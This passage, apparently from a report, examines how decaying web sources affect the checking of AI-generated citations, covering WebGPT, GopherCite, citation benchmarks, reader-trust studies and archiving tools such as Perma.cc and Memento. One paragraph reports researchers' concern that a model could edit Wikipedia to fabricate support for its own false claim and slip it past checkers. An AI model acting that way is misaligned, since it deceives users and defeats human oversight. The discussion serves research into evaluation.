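| Supports the claim | Changed, no longer supports it | The checker rejects a sound claim |
| Does not support the claim | Changed, now supports it | The checker accepts an error |

The US health agency's rewrite of its page on autism and vaccines made an accurate sentence look wrong, but it could also have made a wrong sentence look accurate. Suppose that in October 2025 an assistant had wrongly written that, according to the agency, the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. The page said the opposite at the time, but anyone who checked it after November 19 would have found wording that appeared to confirm the mistake.

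The rarest outcome of source decay is probably that a checker accepts an AI system's error, since the cited page has to change in a way that supports the error. This outcome is also the hardest to notice, because nothing looks wrong to the checker.

### Raters with the passage in front of them

Two early systems avoided most of this by saving the evidence. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages from pages. Each time it quoted a passage, the program saved it with the page's title and site name. The model then wrote its answer from the question and the saved passages.

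Raters compared two answers to the same question, each with its own references, and chose the better one. Nakano and colleagues considered the references crucial, because without them raters would have had to research each subject themselves. They collected about 21,500 comparisons and used about 16,000 of them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model ranked highest. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those people had written using the same browser.

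A few months later, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built GopherCite, a system with stricter quoting. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how GopherCite sent each question to Google Search and had the model write a claim followed by a quotation from one of the results. The software restricted quotations to text that appeared in the retrieved document, so the model couldn't misquote it.

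Raters judged whether each of GopherCite's answers was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. If they needed any extra information to be convinced, they had to mark the answer as unsupported. The answers passed both tests 80% of the time on a set of fact-seeking questions and 67% on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The delay between writing and rating hardly matters in either design, because even a year later, with every source gone, a rater could still see the passage that the model used. Menick and colleagues chose quotations because they are quicker to judge than whole pages, and protection against decay was a side effect. They contrast their system with Google's LaMDA, which showed only a web address.

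A saved passage can still mislead a rater. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the wider evidence. Menick and colleagues found that their model could choose misleading passages even from authoritative sources. A rater who suspects that a quotation is out of context has to open the full page to check, and that page may have changed or disappeared.

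Nakano and colleagues also note that a model with access to web forms could deliberately get a false claim past a checker by editing Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. They thought training would probably reinforce this behaviour if the model happened to try it, but considered the risk very low for WebGPT, which could only send searches and follow existing links. An agent that can fill in forms doesn't have that restriction. If it saved the cited passage after making the edit, the saved copy would not reveal the change, and the checker would need the page's history.

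### Could raters' mistakes end up in a model?

If raters open live links instead of reading saved text, decay could affect what a model learns. No experiment seems to have tested this by comparing a model trained on ratings from decayed links with one trained on ratings from the original text.

In GopherCite's first training stage, the model learned only from answers that raters had marked as both plausible and supported. If raters applied the same rule using live links, a good answer would drop out of the training set when its cited page was dead. The reward model would also learn from the lower rating, and the system trained with it would learn the same preference.

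Random mistakes would do limited damage. On WebGPT's reward scale, a one-point lead means raters prefer the better answer about 73% of the time. If dead links made raters reverse 4% of their choices at random, they would choose the better answer about 71% of the time (0.73 × 0.96 + 0.27 × 0.04). The model would still learn which answer was better, though from a slightly weaker signal.

Systematic mistakes are more worrying, and decay can cause them because it doesn't affect all sources equally. If specialist pages on small sites vanish sooner than the front pages of large organisations, raters will mark down answers that cite the specialist pages. The model could learn to cite front pages instead of the pages that hold the evidence.

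Nakano and colleagues suspected a related bias in their evaluation of WebGPT. When raters compared WebGPT's answers with those of human demonstrators, both came with references. Answers from Reddit, however, sometimes contained links that raters were told not to follow, and the researchers thought this could have biased raters against those answers. They didn't measure the effect, and forbidden links aren't quite the same as links that fail.

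Marking down dead links could also help train models not to invent addresses, since invented links fail in the same way. If raters instead assumed that a dead link was once real, they would protect genuine citations but let invented ones through. Raters can't avoid this trade-off without some record of the original page.

### Scoring citations against the live web

Researchers now often use another AI model to judge whether cited sources support a report's statements. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the research tasks that Rao and colleagues call DRBench. A judge model lists each report's factual statements with the addresses cited for them and removes duplicates. A separate tool then fetches the text of each page, and the judge model checks whether the text supports the statement.

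This produces two scores. Citation accuracy is the share of cited statements that the pages support, and effective citations is the average number of supported statements per task. The four deep research agents scored between 78% (OpenAI) and 90% (Perplexity) for citation accuracy. Chatbots with search ranged from 39% for one Perplexity model to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The first scoring took place within a few months of the reports, so decay had little time to affect it. The method works less well for rescoring old reports, because the judge reads the page as it exists on the day of the test. Since there are only two verdicts, a page that no longer opens must either count against the system or be left out of the calculation, and both rules cause problems.

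Suppose a system makes 100 cited claims and its sources support 80 of them. Eighteen months later, 15% of the pages have disappeared at random, which leaves 68 supported and 17 unsupported claims that can still be checked. If a reviewer counts the claims with missing pages as unsupported, the system's score falls from 80% to 68%, although its report hasn't changed. If the reviewer excludes those claims, the score stays at 80% (68 of 85).

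A system that invented 15 addresses and supported 68 of its other 85 claims would also score 80% under the second rule, even though that rule looks fairer. The two systems get identical scores under either rule, so the evaluator can't tell which one was honest.

These measures are still in use. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) builds a new benchmark on the same tasks, with refined prompts and added checklists. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) applies the original measures of citation accuracy and effective citations. New reports with fresh links cause few problems. But comparing a 2025 system with a 2026 system is fair only if the evaluators checked each system's citations soon after it wrote its reports, or saved the cited pages.

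Some tests avoid source decay by giving judges the source documents. Rashkin and colleagues had people judge summaries against the original articles, descriptions against data tables, and conversational answers against a given document. Nobody had to open a link, so another team could repeat the work in ten years with the same texts.

A test that uses a fixed set of documents can't show whether an AI system finds a suitable page on the web, writes the address correctly or chooses a source that readers will be able to open. It also can't show how well the system performs when the best source has moved.

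*Benchmarking and Error Analysis* scores a system's final answers on benchmarks such as BrowseComp and GAIA by comparing them with reference answers, so the evaluator doesn't need to open any sources. But a system could get full marks for a correct answer even if it cited an invented link. Source decay can also affect these tests, since a question becomes much harder if the only page containing the answer disappears.

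### How much checking can a reader do?

An average report from Google's deep research agent has 113 links, but it requires more checks than that because one page may support several statements. Du and colleagues found that the agent's reports averaged 111 supported statements, with an accuracy of 81%, which implies about 137 cited statements per report. The same calculation gives about 52 for OpenAI's agent. At three minutes a check, checking every cited statement in the Google report would take nearly seven hours.

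Difficult cases take much longer. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 references that their program had flagged as suspicious. That is about 158 references per person, not counting the second review that each reference received.

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers. Of 75 who used AI tools, 65 (87%) said they always verify an AI-supplied reference, even if it looks perfect. Yet 39 of all 94 respondents (41%) admitted to pasting a reference entry from the internet without checking it.

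The researchers suggest that people may be exaggerating their diligence. That is plausible, but these two answers are weak evidence for it, because someone can confirm that every AI-suggested paper exists and still paste in its publication details unchecked. Two-thirds of those who admitted to pasting details unchecked also said they rarely did it.

Only 57% of respondents said they always check that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it. When they can't find the full text, 45% said they are willing to cite a paper from its abstract or title, at least if necessary. So even people who know the rules may cite a source they can't read in full.

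Reviewers, who are supposed to catch errors, seem to open few citation links. Of 30 respondents who had reviewed for leading conferences, two said they frequently open the links in a submission's bibliography to confirm that a paper exists, 13 said they do so occasionally, and 15 said they rarely or never do.

AI users in the survey also reported what they do when an AI tool gives them a reference with a broken link. Sixty percent assume the paper exists and look for it themselves, while 32% assume the AI made it up and discard the reference. Another 5% ask the AI for a different link, and 3% keep the reference but delete the broken link.

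Looking for the paper is usually the best response, though discarding it makes more sense for systems that often invent addresses. These answers come from a small sample of mostly computer science researchers recruited through social media and email, so ordinary users may well check less.

### Do broken links make readers suspicious?

Nakano and colleagues worried in 2021 that citations would make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative and lead people to rely on them too much. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested a version of this concern with 4,927 US adults. Each participant read answers from Google's AI search summaries to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the answers with or without links, among other variations.

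Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. Links raised the average rating by only 0.09 points, about 1.5% of the distance between the lowest and highest possible ratings.

The researchers then replaced one link in some of the answers given to people who saw links. The replacement could be a broken link in five of the questions, and a working link to an irrelevant page in two others. Broken links changed trust by −0.02 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate is precise enough to make a large loss of trust unlikely. The result for irrelevant links is much less certain, because its margin of error is larger than the benefit of adding links.

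Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are broken. Their click data suggest that this is because few people opened the broken links. Participants who saw links clicked only about 0.33 more times per answer than those who saw none. If every extra click opened a source, people opened about one link for every three answers. Most of the available links also still worked.

Readers have to click a broken link to learn that it is broken, so the experiment shows only that such links do little to warn readers in general. People who see the error page may still take it seriously. Visible warnings did lower trust, which fell when the researchers highlighted uncertain statements in orange and fell further when they removed the green highlighting that marked well-supported statements.

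Participants also knew they were in a study and had no personal need for the answers. People might check far more carefully when deciding on a medical treatment, and might never click when asking an idle question. Search companies have the best data on how often people open links in AI answers, but Li and Aral consider them unlikely to publish the experiments that would settle the question.

### What an auditor finds two years later

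Auditors and courts may first review an AI system's answer months or years after the system wrote it. At the rates Pew found for ordinary web pages, a report with 113 working links would lose about 17 of them in 18 months and about 25 in two and a half years.

Source decay also makes a dead link weaker evidence of misconduct. Suppose a system gives 100 links, three of them invented, and all the real pages work on the first day, so every dead link is an invention. If 15% of the real pages have gone after 18 months, about 15 real links are dead along with the three invented ones, and only about one dead link in six is an invention.

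Searching the Wayback Machine would confirm only some of the real sources. If it holds half of the missing pages, about seven real sources still have no snapshot, and the three invented ones make up three in ten of the links that remain unexplained. An auditor could still estimate a system's overall rate of invention by correcting for gaps in the archive, but proving that a particular link was invented would be much harder.

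When a court has to decide whether someone reasonably relied on an AI system's advice, it may need the source's exact wording on the day the system read it. Without a copy from that day, a judge has no reliable way to establish that wording.

### How far do the objections hold?

One objection is that most people check an answer immediately or never, which is largely true of ordinary readers. Pages rarely disappear between the writing of an answer and the first click. Failures on the first day come mainly from outdated search indexes, invented addresses and blocked pages.

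The objection doesn't apply to reports that people keep, forward or build on. Li and Aral's click data also weaken it, because if first readers seldom open the sources, more errors survive until a later check, when the sources have had more time to decay.

When a cited page disappears, readers can often find the same fact elsewhere, as with the boiling point of water. But there may be no second source for a statistic that only one organisation published, or for a statement that an agency later withdrew. Even where a second source exists, it can show only whether the claim is true, not whether the AI system read the source it cited, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the system's next report.

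Other AI systems could check 113 links within minutes of a report's completion, before the pages have had much time to change and faster than any human reader. Their advantage is mostly timing, because an AI checker run two years later finds the same dead pages as a person. It may also mistake a missing record for a fabricated one, as some models did with legal citations in *Who Checks the Citations?*. Even when the automatic checks are early, people still depend on the checker's verdict unless they can see the text it used.

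The best objection is that unsupported claims are a bigger problem than dead links. Du and colleagues' accuracy scores and Rao and colleagues' later link tests cover answers to the same tasks, so the two problems can be compared roughly.

| System | Cited statements that the page did not support | Links dead in the later test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 22.0% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.6% | 18.5% |
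| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 18.2% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 6.3% | 8.5% |

One column counts unsupported statements and the other counts dead links, though some dead links may appear in both. Still, unsupported statements were clearly more common than dead links for three of the five systems. The two were about equal for Google's agent, and only Claude had more dead links. The gap is much wider for the newer commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested, whose links nearly all worked but often failed to support the claims.

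While preparing their experiment, Li and Aral found that two of the nine answers they collected from Google misrepresented the subject or the source. One, about fighting inflation, included measures for fighting deflation, such as raising government spending, and cited an article about deflation. The other said that a vaccine booster was recommended for people aged 19 to 26, but the cited article gave a much wider range. Both sources were available, so a reader could have found the errors by opening them.

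This objection holds for fresh answers, and anyone with an hour to check a new report should use most of it to read the cited pages, not to look for dead links. As those pages decay, later checkers can find fewer of the report's errors. Du and colleagues' figures imply that an average report from OpenAI's agent has 11 or 12 unsupported statements. If pages disappear at random, about two of those errors would lose their source within 18 months and about four within ten years. Checkers could still find the others if the surviving pages still had the text that the agent read.

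## Does saving a copy at the moment of citing solve the problem?

Saving a copy at the moment of citing prevents most of the harm from link rot and content drift when the source is an ordinary public web page. It works less well for paywalled pages, databases and pages built by scripts, and someone has to make the effort. For an AI citation, a useful copy has to contain the text that the system read, and a copy that a reader makes from the finished answer may not contain it.

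### How does Perma.cc work?

Perma.cc is an archiving service that the Harvard Law School Library built for legal and scholarly citations. Perma.cc's *Getting Started* gives the example of a professor who wants to cite the FBI's ten most wanted fugitives list, which changes over time.

1. The professor enters the page's address on Perma.cc's website.
2. Perma.cc's software visits the page and saves an interactive copy and a screenshot.
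3. The software adds the copy to a collection that partner libraries administer, and gives the professor a short new address, called a Perma Link.
4. The professor checks that the copy displays correctly. If the capture failed, the professor can upload an image or a PDF instead.
5. The professor puts the Perma Link in the footnote, usually beside the original address.

A reader who follows the Perma Link sees the saved copy and a link to the live page. According to Perma.cc's *Perma Records & Links*, authors can delete a copy only within 24 hours of making it, but they can make it private later.

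The Bluebook, the main American guide to legal citation, recommends giving both the original address and the archived one. A Perma Link contains only Perma.cc's site name and a code, so if the service went offline, a reader with only that link would not know which page to look for in another archive. Perma.cc advertises links that "will never break", but according to its *FAQ*, it can't guarantee to keep its records forever, though it has a contingency plan in case it has to close. Rhizome's *Announcement to Conifer Users* (2025) set June 2026 as the end of another archiving service, though existing collections were to stay accessible.

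The fourth step is easy to skip, but it matters because software may save an error page or a bot check instead of the source. It also catches wrong addresses. In a small review of court filings by three large US law firms, Perma.cc found a May 2017 brief in which about three-quarters of the 12 links were broken within months. Pages rarely disappear that fast, so some of the addresses may have been wrong from the start, which anyone trying to archive them would have noticed.

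Saving a copy at the moment of citing also helps identify addresses that an AI system has invented. An attempt to save one will usually fail. A good copy from the day of the answer shows that the source existed, so nobody has to guess later from a missing snapshot. A person still has to look at the copy, because some sites return a success code even for a nonsense address, and an archive could save that reply as if it were the source.

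### Finding a page as it was on a given date

Memento is a way to find copies that other people or programs have already made. Van de Sompel and other researchers proposed it in *Memento* (2009), and *HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States* (Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson, 2013) sets out the full specification. An ordinary web request contains only an address, and Memento adds a date. A server called a TimeGate receives both and directs the reader to a snapshot from around that date. The reader can also request a TimeMap, which lists the available snapshots and their dates. The Memento Project's browser extension lets a reader enter the address as usual and pick a date.

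An aggregator extends the search to many archives. It sends the request to all of them, merges the replies and can return the snapshot closest to the requested date. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran the original aggregator. *Routing Memento Requests Using Binary Classifiers* (2016) reports that requests to this aggregator grew from about 1.5 million in March 2015 to over 50 million in December. The laboratory's Time Travel website searched more than 25 archives at once, according to the IIPC, an international association of web archives.

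The snapshot closest in date to a citation may not show the wording that was cited. Suppose an assistant cited the US health agency's vaccine page on October 30, 2025, and the archives had copies only from July 15 and November 25. A search by date would return the November copy, because it is 26 days away and the July copy is 107. But the agency rewrote the page on November 19, so only the July copy could show what the assistant cited. A reader who looked at the TimeMap would at least see that there was an earlier copy to compare.

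Memento, like any search method, can find only copies that exist. Klein and colleagues found no timely snapshot for about three-quarters of the web references in their study.

*Aggregator Reuse and Extension for Richer Web Archive Interaction* (2022) also warned that if a service that searches many archives at once went down, people would have to search each archive separately. Los Alamos closed its Memento project in September 2025 for budget reasons, according to Wikipedia's article on archive.today. Herbert Van de Sompel, posting as hvdsomp (2025) that November, also described the laboratory's service in the past tense. Individual archives that support the Memento protocol, including Perma.cc, can still answer requests for a copy from a particular date.

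### What does a Robust Link contain?

As *Robust Links* explains, a Robust Link is an ordinary web link whose code also includes the original address, the address of a snapshot made around the time of linking, and the date of linking. A script on the page uses this information to let readers open the snapshot if the live page has gone or changed. If the snapshot's archive is unavailable, the script can use Memento to search other archives for the original address on that date.

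The design depends on more components than a footnote does. The project's blog post, Robust Links (2020), acknowledges that the script and style files must stay online, and that searching other archives depends on services run by Los Alamos and Old Dominion University. The closure at Los Alamos has therefore weakened that fallback.

The address and date take little effort to record, and they will remain useful even if all those services close, because a reader can enter them into whatever archive exists at the time. An AI answer that shows only a live link usually omits the date the system read the page, so a reader looking for an old version has to guess which one the system used.

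### Saving and repairing links in bulk

The Internet Archive's Save Page Now service lets anyone save a dated, public snapshot of a page to the Wayback Machine by entering its address, without a library membership. This is the simplest way for an ordinary reader to preserve a source cited in an AI answer.

Wikipedia has the largest repair effort. According to the Internet Archive, the bots InternetArchiveBot and WaybackMedic have helped the Turn All References Blue project fix more than 30 million broken links on hundreds of wikis. The bots rely on copies in the Wayback Machine. The total counts repaired links, so we can't tell from it how many of the copies contain the passage the editor used.

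A repair bot can point only to a copy that already exists. The Internet Archive therefore collects web addresses from a live feed of Wikipedia activity and from services that track news. It has also joined IndexNow, which can notify it of new and updated pages soon after they change. If its crawler visits a page within hours of the edit that cites it, the Archive saves a copy close to the moment of citing, and the editor doesn't have to do anything.

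### What have courts done?

Courts and citation guides mostly encourage archiving without requiring it. In March 2009, the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the US federal courts, decided that all internet materials cited in final opinions should "be considered for preservation", but let each judge decide which sources to save, according to a memo in Eltis, *Appendix*. The Bluebook encourages archiving when a reliable tool, such as Perma.cc, is available. The Florida Style Manual's *Internet Citations* gives similar advice.

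The US Supreme Court was slow to publish its own copies of the web pages it cited. Raizel Liebler, who co-wrote the first count of the Court's dead links, complained about a year later that the Court still had no comprehensive list of the links it cited, although the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, did. By January 2017, the Supreme Court had an archive reaching back to 2005, according to *Maneant Scripta* (2017), a post on the law blog Double Aspect. The blogger looked quickly for equivalents at the UK and New Zealand supreme courts and found none.

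The U.S. Supreme Court promises only that "an attempt is made to capture" cited material as PDFs. PDFs suit reports and articles but can't preserve a video like the one in *Scott v. Harris*.

The Supreme Court of Canada has retroactively located and archived most of the online sources it cited from 1998 to 2016. When an original address no longer worked, staff looked for a version dated as close as possible to the hearing or the judgment, first on the source's own website, then in the government's web archive and others such as the Wayback Machine. The court warns that some of these copies may differ from what was online at the time of the judgment.

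For judgments since 2017, the Canadian court has provided links to archived copies in its list of cited authors. It also prints the original address, but not as a clickable link, so that readers don't open a changed page by mistake.

Use of Perma.cc in American courts grew quickly from a low base. By early 2020, nearly 1,500 court opinions had included Perma Links, about three-quarters of them since 2017. Almost 500 of these opinions appeared in 2019, as did more than 350 briefs with Perma Links. In January 2020, the House of Representatives and the White House used Perma Links in their filings for President Trump's first impeachment trial. Still, 500 opinions is a small share of what American courts issue in a year, though many of the other opinions cite no web pages.

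Perma.cc's *Citation-Based Web Archiving and Copyright* reports that the service had preserved more than 2 million pages after just over seven years of operation, and describes them as cited in over 22,000 scholarly articles and over 2,000 court opinions. That would average about 80 saved pages per document, which is possible for law review articles but high for opinions. Many of the saved pages may be cited in other kinds of documents, or in none.

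Government researchers have also adopted Perma.cc. *Law Library of Congress Implements Solution for Link and Reference Rot* (Stichter, 2016) describes how staff found in 2014 that many footnote links in the library's own legal reports had stopped working. The library wanted readers to be able to open a saved source from the report without searching a separate database. It negotiated changes to Perma.cc's terms, trained its staff and began adding archived links to new reports on October 1, 2015.

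### Do archived citations survive better?

The clearest evidence comes from the Chesapeake group, the law libraries that tested the same 579 addresses every year. By 2012, 37.7% of the documents (about 218) had disappeared from their original addresses. The libraries still had copies of all of them, according to infoDOCKET's *Link Rot* (2012).

The result shows that deliberate copies lasted for four or five years while more than a third of the original addresses failed. It can't show how often a first attempt at capture succeeds, because the sample consisted of documents that the libraries had already captured.

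Copies that weren't made for a particular citation have a more mixed record. Macgregor and Davidson cite a 2007 study by Dimitrova and Bugeja, who could retrieve only about 53% of decayed citations through the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive reports a much better result for about 88,000 links in New York Times articles from 2013. About 40% of the links were dead, but the Wayback Machine had copies of 96% of the addresses, and only about 2% were both dead and unarchived.

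The New York Times result is probably better than is typical. The Internet Archive did not have the links from the earlier study of the newspaper, so it collected its own sample from articles already in the Wayback Machine. Links on archived pages are more likely than others to be archived too, as the Internet Archive acknowledges. It had copies of only 38% of the dead general web pages from the same year.

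A rough calculation shows how much deliberate archiving could help. If a report has 40 links to ordinary web pages and 38% of them vanish in ten years, about 15 will be dead. The Wayback Machine had copies of about half of the dead pages in Pew's general sample, and at that rate a reader would have no source for seven or eight links. If someone had saved every page when it was cited and 90% of the copies were good, that number would fall to one or two. The 90% is an assumption, and the true rate could be lower if pages that are hard to copy also disappear sooner.

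Nobody appears to have checked a large random sample of old Perma Links to measure how often the saved copy supports the claim it is cited for. Such a test would be more useful than another count of dead links, because the main uncertainty is whether the copies had the right content when they were saved.

### What does a DOI guarantee?

A digital object identifier, or DOI, is a permanent name for a document, usually a journal article or a dataset. The publisher registers the DOI with the document's current address. If the document moves and the publisher updates the address, the DOI leads to the new location. This protects against website reorganisation, one of the most common causes of link rot.

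The DOI system doesn't keep a copy of the document. If the publisher removes an article and no one else has it, the DOI can't take the reader to it. If the article is behind a paywall, the DOI takes the reader to the paywall. Most of the pages that AI systems cite, such as news stories and agency websites, have no DOI because their owners don't register them.

Klein and Balakireva (2020), in *On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web*, tested how reliably DOIs lead somewhere. They took a random sample of 10,000 DOIs from more than 93 million that the Internet Archive had collected, and requested each one in four ways. The first request asked only for the headers, the technical details a server sends before a page. The second was a plain request for the page. The third added details that a browser normally sends, such as its name and the cookies it accepts. The fourth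 used a program to operate the Chrome browser.

They sent all four requests from a rented Amazon server, which had no journal subscriptions, and again from the network at Los Alamos, which had some.

| Type of request | Success codes from the Amazon server | Success codes from Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Headers only | 75% | 71% |
| Plain request | 53% | 76% |
| Request with browser details | 71% | 80% |
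| Chrome browser | 88% | 90% |
| All four succeeded | 48% | 67% |

Subscriptions made a large difference. For material that Los Alamos had licensed, 84% of DOIs succeeded with all four methods, compared with 64% for the rest. From the Amazon server, the success rate was 60% for open-access documents and 47% for others.

About 52% of the DOIs that Klein and Balakireva requested from outside failed with at least one of four methods. They conclude that more than half of all requests failed, which misstates this result. The failure rate for requests averaged about 28% across the four methods and was only 12% with Chrome, which is closest to what a person would use. Scholarly publishers were not unusual, since only 54% of 10,000 popular websites returned a success code for all four types of request.

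The result matters more for software than for human readers. A link checker that sent plain requests from a cloud server would report 47% of these DOIs as failures, though most would open in a browser. An archive's crawler can be refused in the same way. The study did not examine what the pages contained, so some of the success codes may have come with a paywall or an error notice.

Klein and Balakireva mention earlier research that found authors often cited the address of an article's web page even when the article had a DOI. That address can break when the publisher redesigns its site, even though the DOI would still work.

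### Which sources are hard to save?

Perma.cc accepts only pages that are free to read, which excludes many journal articles and news stories. Paywalls, logins and heavy scripts also keep many pages out of the Wayback Machine. An author with access can sometimes save a PDF privately, but that does not help readers without access.

A snapshot of a database can preserve one page of search results, which may be enough if the citation concerns a single number. But the reader can't use it to run another search or see how the database's owner produced the figure. Perma.cc also saves only the page at the address it receives, not the pages or files linked from it. If an agency's summary page links to a spreadsheet that holds the evidence, the author has to save the spreadsheet separately.

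Copying a page also raises copyright questions. Perma.cc argues that its copies are fair use, an exception in American copyright law for purposes such as scholarship, criticism and news reporting. To support that position, it keeps its copies out of search engines, links prominently to the live page and responds to takedown notices. After a valid notice, it moves the copy to a private archive that ordinary readers can't open. Site owners can also opt out of public display in advance.

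Perma.cc says it is hard to imagine a more straightforward case of fair use, but also notes that courts had not ruled on how the exception applies to web archiving. Its argument rests partly on its narrow purpose and its supervision by libraries. A company that publicly reposted every page its AI product cited would have a weaker argument for fair use, because it would be copying far more pages for commercial reasons.

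Perma.cc is free for academic libraries and courts, whose members can save as many pages as they like. Other individuals get ten free links as a trial and then pay, for example, $10 a month for ten links or $20 for 20. At a dollar a link, saving the 113 sources in an average report from Google's deep research agent would cost $113. Spending a minute checking each copy would take almost two hours. Software can submit the addresses to Perma.cc, but a person or another program would still have to check the copies.

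### Why a copy may not match what the AI read

An author who archives a page while reading it has good reason to think the copy matches what they read. A reader who archives the links in an AI answer does so after the system has finished, and the pages may have changed by then. At the rate Pew found for recent pages, a reader who waited a month to save 113 links would find one or two missing, and others might have new text.

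Saving a page immediately does not fully solve the problem, because the system may have read an older copy from a search index. Suppose that on November 20, 2025, an assistant cited the US health agency as saying that vaccines do not cause autism, and the assistant's search index still held the agency's page from early November. The assistant would have reported that text correctly. But a reader who saved the live page a minute later would have captured the version posted the day before, which called the statement "not an evidence-based claim".

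The snapshot would then have the same date as the answer and appear to contradict it. An auditor comparing the two would have strong but misleading evidence that the assistant had misreported its source. Without a snapshot, the auditor would at least know that the evidence was missing.

A website may also send different text to different visitors. Klein and Balakireva found that the response to a single DOI can depend on the type of request and the network it comes from. An AI company's crawler might therefore receive the full article while an archive's crawler is refused, even if both visit at the same time.

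A reader can reduce the uncertainty with the method Jones and colleagues used for scholarly references. If snapshots of the page from before and after the answer have the same text, the system very probably read that text too, provided its index was not older than the earlier snapshot. If they differ, the reader can check the claim against both, but can't tell which version the system used unless the system recorded it.

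## Can the archives themselves be relied on?

Comparing snapshots works only if an archive has copies of the page and has not altered them. In 2025 and 2026, hundreds of news sites tried to block the Wayback Machine, making copies of their articles harder to find. In February 2026, Wikipedia editors found that the operator of another large archive, archive.today, had altered some of its snapshots. The Wayback Machine is still the first place to look for a lost source, but it is now riskier to treat a missing snapshot as a sign that a citation was fabricated, or one archive's copy as proof of what a page said.

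### Why are publishers shutting out the Wayback Machine?

Website owners can use a public file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that archives use to collect web content, not to visit certain pages. A crawler can ignore this file, but it can't get past a server that refuses its requests. The New York Times has used both methods. It added one of the Internet Archive's crawlers to its robots.txt file at the end of 2025, and it confirmed that it was also "hard blocking" the crawlers, according to a report by Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard, quoted in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*.

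In January 2026, Nieman Lab's reporters searched a database of robots.txt files from 1,167 news sites and found that 241 disallowed at least one of four crawlers associated with the Internet Archive. USA Today Co., the largest newspaper publisher in the United States, owned most of those 241 sites. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) updated the count in May to 382 sites, 342 of them local.

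The real increase was probably smaller than these figures show. For the second count, Deck and Tameez also checked some robots.txt files that weren't in the database and searched for blocks on the crawler Heritrix and its variants, so some of the "new" sites may already have had blocks in January.

Some publishers have also blocked the wrong program. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that 23 major news sites block a crawler called ia_archiverbot. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, told Deck and Tameez that the service doesn't use that crawler.

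The publishers are restricting the Internet Archive mainly because AI companies might collect their articles from it without permission or payment. A Times spokesperson objected that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access" to the paper's work. Robert Hahn, who handles licensing at The Guardian, was more worried about the Archive's API, which lets programs request data in bulk. He considered the Wayback Machine itself "less risky" because its data is less well structured, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

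Replying for the Archive in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Graham called the concerns "understandable, but unfounded". The Archive limits how fast anyone can request pages, filters traffic and watches for new patterns of scraping (automated copying). On its help page about the dispute, it also points out that none of the publishers Nieman Lab interviewed could give direct evidence that an AI company had taken their content from the Wayback Machine.

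Even so, the publishers' fear is not unreasonable. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* mentions a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training sets. According to DW's *Digital memory at stake* (2026), Graham has confirmed that several companies sent the Archive tens of thousands of requests per second, at times overloading its servers. DW treats this traffic as proof that bots were collecting news articles to train AI models. The traffic does show that companies were copying from the archive on a huge scale, but not which pages they took or why.

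Not every block is a response to AI. Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA*, notes that the Times was already blocking one of the Internet Archive's crawlers in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Publishers aren't responsible for every gap in the archive either. Captures of news publications fell by 87% between May and October 2025 because of trouble with the Archive's own projects, according to Wikipedia's article *Wayback Machine*.

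The dispute was still unresolved by late November 2026. Fines Schlumberger reports that the blocking had grown since January and that no publisher had offered any proof of scraping through the archive. Some news organisations are working with the Archive instead. The Archive has begun training newsrooms in digital preservation, starting with 33 outlets and aiming for 300 by the end of 2027, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). Internet Archive announced in 2026 that more than 250,000 articles from the online magazine Salon are available in the Wayback Machine.

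### Blocked crawlers and hidden copies

These publishers' measures have quite different effects on someone looking for an old article, though news reports often describe them all as "blocking" the archive.

| Publisher's measure | Can the Archive save new articles? | Can readers open old snapshots? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in robots.txt | Possibly | Yes | Many local newspapers |
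| Server refuses the crawler | No | Yes, unless the publisher has them removed | The New York Times |
| Articles filtered out of the archive's public tools | Yes | No | The Guardian |
| Site excluded from the Wayback Machine | Unclear | No | Des Moines Register |

The entry in the first row is "possibly" because the Archive stopped treating robots.txt as decisive in 2017. Since then, according to Fines Schlumberger, changing the file has not removed pages the Archive already holds, and a publisher who wants them taken down has to ask. Nieman Lab's counts therefore show how many publishers have tried to keep the Archive out, but fewer may have succeeded.

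The Guardian lets the Internet Archive crawl its site but has its articles filtered out of the Archive's API and the Wayback Machine's URL search, though its homepages and topic pages still appear. If the Archive keeps the hidden copies, the publisher could later agree to release them. If a publisher deletes an article that no crawler could reach, the article is lost unless somebody else saved it.

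However, hiding copies harms checking more immediately, because it also affects old articles. In 2024, a reader looking up a 2015 Des Moines Register article might have found a snapshot, but the same search now returns a message that the address "has been excluded from the Wayback Machine". From that message, the reader can at least tell that the publisher or the Archive has restricted the site, whereas a program that checks only whether a snapshot is available may just record "no".

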